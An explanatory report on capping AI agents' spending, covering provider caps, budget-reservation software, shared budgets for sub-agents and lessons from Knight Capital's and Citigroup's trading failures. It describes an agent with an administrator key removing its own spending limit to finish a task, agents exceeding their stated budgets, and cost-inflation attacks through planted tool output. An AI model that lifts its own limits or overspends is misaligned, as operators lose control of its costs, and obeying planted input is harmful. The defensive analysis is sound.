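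Stopping a single agent can also be difficult. *Runaway Agent Issue*, a user's complaint on the software site GitHub, describes an agent on AgentCore that was stuck in a loop. The user found no way to stop only that session, so they revoked the permissions it was using. According to the complaint, this worked within 30 to 60 seconds, much faster than any cap based on billing data, but it also broke every other session that relied on the same permissions. The user asked AWS for a way to end a single session and a cost limit for each session. AWS's newer session policies partly meet the request for a cost limit.

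Letting a runaway agent continue can be disruptive too. The accounting agent ran up $50,000 in charges and also interrupted its company's business transactions. When an agent is already doing this kind of damage, stopping it early may well be less disruptive.

### How a cap softens

The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies. These firms were supposed to cover their costs from revenue, but the state usually rescued those that made a loss, for example with a subsidy or cheap credit. Managers who expected a rescue had less reason to control costs. A cap on an agent's spending can soften in a similar way if someone reliably provides more money when the agent reaches it.

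Automatic reloading does this without anyone deciding each time. Google recommends it to prepaid customers so that their service isn't interrupted, and gives the example of adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. An agent spending $272 an hour would trigger a reload about every 22 minutes. If the operator starts with $100 and sets a monthly limit of $500 on reloads, the agent can spend $600 plus any overshoot before it stops. At the same rate, that takes a little over two hours. The operator's manual purchases don't count towards the monthly reload limit.

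If a prepaid balance goes below zero, Google deducts the debt from the customer's next purchase, so a customer who continues pays for the overshoot.

A person can lift Google Cloud's spend cap with one click, and the emails announcing that spending has reached the cap include instructions. The cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless the customer also raises the amount. Suppose the historian has a $100 cap on Gemini, and her agent reaches it on the 3rd of the month, halfway through a letter. She lifts the cap so the agent can finish, then forgets about it. At $6 an hour for the model, 27 more days of running would cost her about $3,900. If she had also raised the cap to $110, the agent would have stopped again after spending $10 or so more.

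Moving a project between billing accounts has a similar effect. Google Cloud deletes the project's spend caps on the old account and restores service if a cap had paused it. A cap set through Google's Gemini site moves with the project, but the recorded spending resets to zero. An administrator might make either change for ordinary accounting reasons without realising that it gives the agent more to spend.

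All the monthly caps also reset automatically. An agent with a $1,000 cap can spend $1,000 on the last day of one month and another $1,000 on the first day of the next, and over a year it can spend $12,000. This isn't softening in Kornai's sense, since the operator agreed to the resets in advance.

Some spending limits rise as customers spend more. Google automatically moves customers to its third tier once they have paid $1,000 in total and 30 days have passed since their first payment, which raises their monthly limit from $2,000 to at least $20,000. OpenAI also raises customers' tiers as their spending grows, according to its *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*. This is convenient for a growing business, but a runaway agent can produce the same rise in payments. Limits that customers set themselves provide better protection because they don't rise with spending.

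Refunding or waiving a bill protects the operator from the loss, but it can't take back computing power that an agent has already used. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an Australian consultant owed about $18,400 after someone misused an exposed key. According to Tech & Business, an account upgrade took effect when the charges passed $1,000, and the consultant no longer has to pay the bill. AWS similarly gave up most of its claim in the DN42 case, if the operator's account is right.

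Kornai's argument depends on what people expect, so it applies to an agent's operator, who might count on a refund, and not to an agent caught in a loop. An operator who expects the provider to waive 70% of any accidental bill expects to lose only $3,000 in a $10,000 accident, and has less reason to spend an afternoon setting up limits. This effect is probably modest for individuals at the moment, because refunds are uncertain. The Australian consultant needed several days just to reach a human in customer support. A large company with a good relationship with its provider may be more confident of getting a refund.

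A more serious case is an agent that can loosen the constraint itself, whereas Kornai's firms had to persuade the state to rescue them. According to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, a program with an organisation's administrator key can delete or raise the organisation's hard limit in a single request. An ordinary agent doesn't need this key, but an operator might provide it to an agent that manages their cloud accounts. The agent could then remove the limit only to finish its task. AWS recommends placing cost controls outside the agent's control loop, so that nobody can get the agent past a budget by manipulating its instructions. This separation also protects against an agent that treats the cap as an obstacle.

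Many organisations never set a cap at all. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports that one company spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to limit usage on its employees' licences. The figure rests on the word of one AI consultant describing a client, and Axios names neither of them. It would be about $5,000 per employee at a company of 100,000 people and $50,000 at a company of 10,000, which is much harder to believe.

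The company could have set limits. According to ProPakistani (2026), Anthropic's pricing page lists spending limits for each user and for the whole organisation. Even a cap that took effect slowly would have prevented most of the spending, because it continued for a month. At a steady rate, $500 million a month is nearly $17 million a day. With a cap of $10 million and a delay of a day, the company would have paid about $27 million, roughly a twentieth of the reported bill. If it did have 100,000 employees, a limit of $200 a month for each of them would have kept the bill to $20 million plus any overshoot.

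## Software that refuses a call before it is paid for

A provider's cap takes effect late because the provider first has to measure and price what the agent has used. An operator can avoid this delay with software that estimates the cost of each model call in advance and refuses any call that the remaining budget might not cover. This works well for one agent making predictable calls, but is harder when several agents share a budget or a call's cost is difficult to predict.

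### Overruns in agent software

Khan's catalogue of overruns draws on public bug reports from 21 open-source projects, most of them frameworks for building agents. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan searched for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", kept 110 of 167 candidate reports, and counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed overruns. Most of the others are requests for a budget feature or maintainers' admissions that theirs was missing or broken.

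Two people labelled the reports independently and agreed in 101 of 113 comparisons, or 89.4%. Since they would sometimes agree by luck, Khan uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.837, which is high and implies that the raters would have agreed about 35% of the time by chance. But they were choosing between four labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, feature request and maintainer's comment), which don't correspond exactly to confirmed overruns. Khan concedes that the figure of 63 depends partly on where one draws the line between a bug and a feature request.

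The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44, so the counts by cause are rough. Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step, account for 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 concern costs that the software didn't show properly. In 13, the agent's context (the text it sends to the model with each call) kept growing. Another 11 involve agents that passed work to sub-agents.

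The recorded losses are modest. The largest, reported by one user, is about $2,150 and makes up most of the total. Another user spent $235 on Anthropic's Claude Code in four days. Maintainers often fixed the bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. Such cases could easily be missing from the record, because people rarely file bug reports about overruns that were prevented.

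The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently developed projects, but it can't show how common they are, because Khan looked for projects with cost problems. As a check, Khan also took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost and found likely cases in 12. Only one person coded this second sample, often from little more than a title and the first comment. Even if all the cases are real, 12 in 20 is the share of projects with at least one complaint, which is a poor guide to the share of agents that overspend. The yearly counts, which rise from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, are also a poor guide to that share, because many more people were using agents by 2025.

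### The $47,000 loop

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a much larger loss, a story other writers have often repeated. In late 2025, an engineering team ran a research system of four agents. Two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification and continued for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. The team had set no budget limit or stopping condition and wasn't monitoring costs as they arose.

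Ye and Tan cite one source for this, a November 2025 article about agent "horror stories" on the website Tech Startups. They don't name the team or the provider, and they mention an invoice but don't reproduce it. This is an anecdote with weaker evidence than the DN42 case, in which named witnesses watched the agent work. The amount is also about 22 times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue, although a company has little reason to report such a bill on a public bug tracker.

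These figures are possible but would require heavy use. Over eleven days, $47,000 is about $178 an hour, a lower rate than the DN42 agent's. At the $2 per million input tokens assumed for the historian's agent, the two agents would have had to send about 89 million tokens an hour, or one 200,000-token message every eight seconds. Agents that resend a long and growing conversation with every call could do this, and on a more expensive model they would need fewer tokens to spend the same amount.

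If the story is true, almost any cap would have helped. At that rate, a $1,000 cap that took a full day to take effect would have limited the bill to about $5,300.

### Reserving the money first

Software can enforce a cap more tightly by reserving money before each call. The method has six steps:

1. Estimate the most that the call could cost.
2. Compare this with the available balance, and refuse the call if the balance is too small.
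3. Reserve the estimated amount, so that no other call can use it.
4. Send the call to the provider.
5. When the response arrives, deduct the cost that the provider reports.
6. Release whatever remains of the reservation.

The estimate for a model call has two parts:

> highest cost = (most input tokens × input price) + (output limit × output price)

The operator chooses the output limit and sends it with the call. The input is already written, but each provider divides text into tokens differently, so Khan's software estimates the number of input tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin.

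Suppose the historian has a $100 cap and her agent has spent $99.80. The next call can use at most 60,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, so at her prices it could cost up to $0.12 + $0.05 = $0.17. The software reserves 17 of the remaining 20 cents. The model then writes only 1,000 tokens, so the call costs 13 cents and the software releases the other 4. That leaves 7 cents, so the software refuses another call of the same size, and the agent finishes at $99.93.

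At every step,

> money spent + money reserved ≤ cap

A new reservation can't break this rule, because the software makes one only if there is room for it. Settling a call can't break it either, as long as the call costs no more than the software reserved. If a call fails, Khan's software keeps the whole reservation as though the agent had spent it. This may overstate what the agent spent, but it can't break the rule.

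Many existing tools check only after a call has returned, or count steps instead of money. Khan ran a looping task with a cap of two cents 30 times on each of five such tools, and all five exceeded the cap every time, while the reservation software never did. But Khan had removed nearly all randomness from the model's answers, so 30 runs amount to little more than one observation per tool. Another 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness are better evidence, and the reservation software never exceeded its cap in those either.

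The two-cent cap also makes checking before a call, rather than after, look more important than it usually is, because a single call can push spending over such a small cap. With a $100 cap and calls that cost at most 17 cents, a tool that tracks spending and checks after each call would overshoot by at most 17 cents. Checking first becomes important when single calls are expensive or when many run at once.

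### Two sub-agents and one balance

Suppose an agent has $10 left and two sub-agents each want to make a call that costs $8. The first checks the balance, finds $10 and sends its call. The second checks before that call returns and the software records its cost, so it also finds $10 and sends its own. Together they spend $16, which is $6 more than the agent had. Ten sub-agents doing the same would spend $80.

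Each sub-agent followed the rule, but the software left a gap between checking the balance and changing it. A lock closes this gap by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. The first sub-agent then reserves $8, the second finds only $2 left, and the software refuses the second call. The software could instead give each sub-agent its own $5. This is just as safe, but neither sub-agent could afford its call, so the $10 would go unused.

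Khan tested these arrangements with three sub-agents working at the same time. In the main test, each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software estimated the cost at 31. The table gives the cap and the average spending in thousandths of a cent.

| Arrangement | Cap | Calls allowed | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
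| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split three ways, higher cap | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Lock in another programming language, shorter prompt | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The abstract mentions three safe versions, but Khan reports results for four. As in the earlier test, the runs were almost identical, so the 30 out of 30 result shows how the failure happens but doesn't estimate how often it would happen in practice. The unsafe version fails here because three calls cost 69 and the cap is 60. With a cap of 69 or more, it would have stayed within budget, and its programmer might never have noticed the fault.

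The safe versions were also stricter than they needed to be. With the lock, the software released the unused part of the first call's reservation, which left 37, enough for another reservation of 31. If the software had let the other sub-agents wait instead of refusing them at once, it could have served two of the three.

Khan's own software is written in the language Rust to guard against developers forgetting the lock. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the code owns each value. Khan uses this to forbid copying a budget or spending it twice, so a program that does either won't compile. The cap is no tighter than with a correct lock, and for a single agent a four-line Python counter worked equally well. Few developers could adopt Khan's software directly, since none of the 21 projects is written in Rust.

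### What the guarantee costs and where it fails

To be safe, the software has to reserve enough money for each call's worst case, which rarely happens. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what calls cost. Reserving too much doesn't raise the bill, because the software releases the excess afterwards, but it limits how many calls can run at once and leaves the last part of the budget unusable.

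In a trial with a $0.05 cap, the software allowed 22 tasks, refused 18 and stopped with $0.0404 spent. The tasks had cost about $0.0018 each, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more. But the software reserved 5.64 times the actual cost of each task, or about $0.0104, which was slightly more than it had left. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought reservations close to the actual cost, but added about one to two seconds to every call.

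Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem because it can make the estimate too low. According to Khan, it can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output. Suppose the historian's agent switches to a reasoning model whose output limit doesn't count hidden tokens. It has 20 cents left, and the software reserves 17 for the next call. The input costs 12 cents, the 1,000 visible tokens cost 1 cent, and 50,000 hidden tokens cost another 50 cents. The call therefore costs 63 cents and puts the agent 43 cents over its cap, even though the software's arithmetic was correct.

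Some providers let customers limit reasoning separately. The operator can then reserve for the full reasoning allowance, which restores the guarantee but makes reservations even larger. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on tasks with extended reasoning.

The software also depends on the provider keeping its prices the same and reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of each call's cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. The average excess across all 1,000 was 13.9%. When the provider reported only a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by about 138% on average. Checking against the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to about 23%, which suggests that an operator should periodically compare the software's running total with the provider's bill.

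### Three broader designs

Reservation limits what calls cost, while other designs also limit how agents divide up work, retry it and recover from errors. Ye and Tan attach a "contract" to each agent that sets out its task and its limits on resources and time. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) limits how often agents may repeat steps of a job. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defends agents against people who try to run up their costs.

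| Design | Main guarantee | What it assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Contracts* | Sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's | A monitor can stop an agent between calls | Four experiments with 24 to 70 tasks each |
| *Bounded Loops* | A maximum number of attempts, known before the job starts | Every attempt ends, and the whole job shares one limit on repairs | Attempts matched the prediction in all 13 cases, with a scripted worker |
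| *Bounded Autonomy* | Total token use stays within fixed budgets | No call exceeds its estimate, and attackers can't reach the controlling software | Tests on ordinary tasks and under attack |

Only the second of these guarantees has a full mathematical proof of its limit, and that limit is on the number of attempts. It caps spending only if the cost of each attempt is also capped. For example, a job limited to 30 attempts at no more than $2 each can cost at most $60.

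### Why separate caps need a shared total

If every agent has its own cap, the total they can spend depends on how many agents there are, and some agents can start others. Suppose an operator gives an agent a $20 cap, and each agent may start two more with the same cap. After three generations of sub-agents there are 15 agents, which can spend $300 in total. After ten there are 2,047, which can spend $40,940 without any agent exceeding its own cap.

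Ye and Tan prevent this by making an agent pay for its sub-agents out of its own budget:

> sum of the sub-agents' budgets ≤ the parent's budget

The rule also applies whenever a sub-agent delegates, so however many agents there are, together they can never receive more than the first agent's $20. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and returning unused money to a common pool. The pool reduces the waste from splitting a balance into shares too small to use.

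Ye and Tan tested the rule on a chain of three agents that researched 50 topics and found no violations, meaning that the software never handed out more than the total budget. One agent still exceeded its share, using 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor receives a call's token count only after the call returns. They acknowledge that a single call can exceed the budget.

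Khan nevertheless describes *Agent Contracts* as refusing calls in advance, and found that it stayed within budget as reliably as the reservation software. But in an earlier comparison, the *Agent Contracts* software had failed with an internal error on every trial, so Khan then used parts of it and enforced the cap separately. The results may therefore partly reflect Khan's test setup.

Retries need a shared total as well. In *Bounded Loops*, a job consists of steps, and an independent check decides whether each step has succeeded. If a later step fails, the software can send the work back to an earlier one, which then gets a fresh set of attempts, as do the steps that depend on it. The maximum is

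> total attempts ≤ (1 + repair rounds allowed) × sum of the attempts allowed per step

A job with two repair rounds and three steps that allow 4, 3 and 3 attempts can make at most 3 × 10 = 30 attempts. The operator can work this out before starting the job.

The proof depends on a single count of repair rounds for the whole job, which nothing resets. Suppose each step instead had its own repair allowance, and a repair refilled it along with the attempts. Two steps could then keep sending work back to each other forever, and both would always have some allowance left. (If nothing refilled the allowances, they would eventually run out, but the operator would have to add them all up to know when.)

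### A time limit that nothing enforced

While preparing their paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered that their software didn't properly enforce its time limits. All 69 job definitions they shipped included a limit, which the software displayed to the operator before each run. But the software checked the elapsed time against the limit only between attempts, so the limit couldn't stop an attempt that was already running. A job with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting ended it.

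When Bhardwaj and colleagues began enforcing the time limits, they found that most were far too short. Of the 69 jobs, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The demonstration program they used for testing finished an attempt in 0.4 seconds, so it never came near the limit, but real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds. If the limits had worked from the beginning, real agents would have failed at once and somebody would have corrected the limits.

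They now allow 90 seconds per attempt, and recommend checking, for every limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If no test would fail, the limit may well have no effect. The repaired time limit is still not exact, because the check at the end of an attempt can run for as long as the limit itself. A job with a 15-minute limit can therefore take up to 30 minutes.

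Hard caps can cut work off in the middle, so the repaired software also reserves part of the permitted time for the agent to write a note on its progress for whoever continues the job. The reserve comes out of the original limit, so the maximum stays the same. A budget could work the same way. The historian might let her agent spend $95 on transcription and keep the last $5 for recording which letters it had finished.

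A separate rule stops a job after a set number of attempts that change nothing. With that number set to three, an agent that was stuck from the start stopped after three of its ten allowed attempts. This rule is useful for retry loops, the most common cause in Khan's catalogue, because a cap on money alone lets a loop continue until it has spent the whole budget.

### Attacks that run up the bill

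An attacker without access to an operator's account can still make the operator's agent spend more by controlling some of the web pages, documents or tool results it reads. *Bounded Autonomy* covers three such attacks.

In one attack, the attacker hides useless text in a tool's response. The agent keeps the response in its context and sends it to the model again with every later call. At $2 per million input tokens, reading 20,000 useless tokens once costs 4 cents, but sending them with 50 calls costs $2. In another, the tool returns an enormous response, which is expensive to process and may lead the agent to write at length or use more tools. In the third, the tool returns false errors, so the agent keeps retrying or changing its plan. Chen, Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times.

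Their defence divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks, each with a token budget that isn't refilled if the agent retries or makes a new plan. Every call passes through a gateway, a program that first reserves tokens for it, much as Khan's software reserves money. A subtask counts as finished only when separate software, rather than the agent, confirms the result, for instance by looking up an order in the shop's database. A subtask that runs out of tokens can draw on a shared recovery pool, which is never refilled either. Chen, Lyu and colleagues report that the defence limited token use under attack and still let agents complete ordinary tasks.

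An attacker can still interrupt the work. If false errors use up both a subtask's budget and the recovery pool, the agent stops with the job unfinished. The cap has limited the operator's financial loss, as intended, but an attacker who wanted to shut down a customer-service agent has succeeded. A larger budget makes this harder but raises the maximum the operator can lose in an attack.

The gateway holds the passwords and keys for the models and tools, so the agent can't bypass it by calling a provider directly. Khan also recommends a provider's cap as an outer layer, since no program on the operator's side can get around it.

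### Telling an agent its budget

Operators can also write the budget into the agent's instructions, which costs almost nothing and needs no extra software. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement because the agent may ignore it. They cite a 2024 study by Han and colleagues in which models that were told their token budget used 68% fewer tokens, while their accuracy fell by less than 5%. But when the budget was tight, the models often exceeded it. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who used additional training to help models keep to a budget more precisely, which suggests that instructions alone weren't enough.

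The agent that used 56,000 tokens is another example, since Ye and Tan had included its 40,000-token budget in its instructions. This was one trial out of 50, so agents may stay within stated budgets most of the time, but a hard cap must also stop the exceptions. An agent that is stuck in a loop or following an attacker's instructions is probably less likely to keep track of its spending.

Stated budgets may still save a good deal of money. In another experiment, Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems. Some runs had a 50,000-token budget, a maximum of three rounds and regular messages about how much of each remained. The others had no token budget, up to six rounds and no such messages. The budgeted runs used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the average of 34,606 for the others.

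The token cap can't have caused that reduction directly. Given the average and variance Ye and Tan report, no run with limits can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the cap. The reduction must have come from the limit on rounds, the messages about the budget, or both. Because Ye and Tan changed these together, the experiment can't show how much the messages contributed.

The agents with limits also solved fewer problems, 37 instead of 42. The difference could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out that agents give up too early when they know their budget is limited. An operator who wants both savings and a firm ceiling can state one budget in the instructions and enforce a somewhat higher one in software. The historian might tell her agent to finish within $80 and have the software refuse calls at $100, so that the agent has a chance to stop at the end of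 a letter.

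## Preset financial limits in automated trading: Knight Capital and Citigroup

Since 2011, US law has required stockbrokers to check orders against a financial limit before sending them to the market. Trading software can commit millions of dollars in a second, so a limit that takes effect minutes late, as many cloud caps do, would be of little use. But preset limits failed badly at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup's London business in 2022.

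### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Some brokers had been letting customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them.

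The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance. They must also catch likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders or ones with an unreasonable price or size. The threshold check amounts to

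> exposure from earlier orders + exposure from the new order ≤ threshold

Exposure means the money at risk. Earlier orders count toward it as soon as the broker sends them, even if they haven't yet led to a trade. One commenter asked the SEC to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because a program can build up exposure very quickly. Software that reserves money for a model call before sending the call follows the same principle.

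Because some trading strategies place many orders and complete only a few, the SEC lets a broker count open orders at less than their full value if a reasonable model supports this. Suppose a customer with a $10 million threshold usually completes 5% of its orders. The broker could allow it $200 million of open orders. If a market shock completed all of them, the exposure would be 20 times the threshold. Khan's reservation software avoids this risk by assuming the worst case.

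A broker can also divide a limit among exchanges. In the SEC's example, a broker splits a $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges. The broker can't use the unused part of one exchange's limit to raise the limit at another, so some of the total may go unused, as can happen when sub-agents split a balance.

Each broker chooses its own thresholds. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker should be ready to show how its thresholds meaningfully limit exposure. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so that customers can't raise their own limits. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

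### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, was already subject to the rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router received large "parent" orders and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. The router had once used code called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

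In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician left the code off one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, seven servers processed orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

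The unwanted trades collected in an internal account that had a $2 million limit on its total position. But Knight hadn't connected this limit to the software that sent orders, so the software kept sending them after the account passed it. Someone had to notice the problem and intervene to enforce the limit. Knight's monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had taken place, raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so its users had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where these came from because the account held trades from several sources.

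Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in roughly one second. The table shows roughly how much money Knight would have saved if the limit had been connected, assuming that its positions grew steadily and that it lost about 7% of their value, as it eventually did.

| When the router stops | Position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
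| At the $2 million limit | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 10 seconds later | $27 million | $1.9 million |
| 10 minutes later | $1.5 billion | $104 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early losses would probably have been smaller than this, since small positions are easier to sell without moving the price. The rule also called for a threshold covering the whole firm, which would have had to be much higher than $2 million. With a hypothetical threshold of $200 million, the router would have stopped after about 80 seconds and the loss would have been around $14 million.

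Knight could also have caught the fault without measuring money. The SEC criticised it for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed that 212 orders had produced millions. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

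Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Before the accident, Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's controls stopped most of a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked a field that should have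 shown the total value, but its price feed was unavailable and the software had used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

Citigroup's system had hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and soft blocks, which they could. It displayed 711 warnings in a single window, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the safety of UK banks, 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling. Another window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

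| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Let through after the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

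The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. In principle, 349 orders just below the dollar limit could have added up to nearly $700 billion. Separate caps on sub-agents have the same weakness when no limit covers their combined spending.

Citigroup had a soft block on the total value of a basket, set at $100 million, but because of the missing price data, the warning showed only that the system couldn't find the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on basket totals since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Eleven days after the accident, Citigroup added one in London, set at $4 billion, and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

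The new limit on baskets is still about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would allow a $3.9 billion mistake. Because a limit has to leave room for the largest legitimate trade, it catches absurd errors better than moderately large ones. The same is true of an AI agent's cap when the operator sets it high enough for the agent's biggest job.

The slow pace of selling probably prevented a much larger loss. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, and it sold about $100 million a minute on average. After 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion, partly because other controls had suspended many of the orders. This gave the trader time to notice a strange position and cancel the rest, which took several attempts. One monitoring team, which was covering for absent colleagues, didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders, and another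 didn't send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time without following a trade through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018.

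### What carries over to AI agents

According to *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of controls for trading agents, brokers now let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. SEC staff apply the market access rule to both manual and automated orders, so it should also cover an agent's orders for US securities. Operators of other agents have no equivalent legal duty, but they can copy much of the rule's design.

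Above all, a limit has to be connected to the process it is meant to restrict. Knight's $2 million limit was like a budget that an operator enters on a dashboard, but that doesn't stop the agent's key from working once the agent exceeds it.

Operators should also enforce the limit outside the agent, as AWS recommends for cost controls. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examines weaknesses in trading systems built on language models, gives the same advice. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes prototypes in which a model translates a written policy into limits, but objects that this makes the check less predictable, when it should give the same answer every time. A model could still draft the limits if a person reviewed them and ordinary software enforced them.

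Citigroup's 711 warnings are a reason not to rely on human approval alone. An operator who receives hundreds of requests a day will probably start approving them without reading. The operator is more likely to review requests carefully if there are only a few and they concern large totals, and a hard limit still works if the operator approves one without reading it.

Operators also need a quick way to stop everything. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. For an agent that rents computers, the equivalent would include shutting down its running machines.

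Requiring such controls doesn't ensure that they work. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, reports that some firms still set unreasonable thresholds, leave certain types of order out of their checks or depend on vendors' tools that they don't understand.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Orders reach US stock exchanges through brokers that are legally responsible for them, so the broker is a convenient place to enforce a limit. Coverage is still incomplete, because the rule requiring these limits doesn't apply to ordinary futures contracts, and a customer with two brokers has a separate limit at each. An AI agent may buy from a cloud company, a model provider and a data seller through separate accounts, so only a gateway that handled every payment could check its total spending.

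A broker can also estimate an order's value fairly well in advance, because it knows the number of shares and their recent price. With a rented machine, as in the DN42 case, nobody knows the total cost at the time of the request. Trading checks can lack a price too, as Citigroup's did when a price feed was missing. It is safer to refuse any order the system can't value, and an agent's gateway could likewise refuse any purchase it can't value.

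The largest difference is in harm to other people. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved more than 10%, and some other traders got worse prices as a result. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of Citigroup starting to sell, although the FCA says only that the two coincided. Smaller trades generally disturb prices less, so a limit on a broker's exposure also protects other traders, which was one of the SEC's aims.

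Brokers still need other restrictions. Rule 15c3-5 also requires them to control who can use their trading systems and to block trades in securities that a customer isn't allowed to buy or sell. *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley, reports that FINRA thinks autonomous AI agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. These restrictions matter more for an agent that can do harm without spending much, as the historian's agent could by publishing the letters.

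## Harm that costs little: deleted databases and smart-contract theft

Even a cap that takes effect instantly can't prevent harm that an agent causes before reaching it. Coding agents have deleted companies' live databases within seconds, and in simulations agents have stolen millions of dollars from financial software. A cap does limit how many attempts an agent can make, but the same budget tends to buy more attempts as prices fall.

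### Two deleted databases

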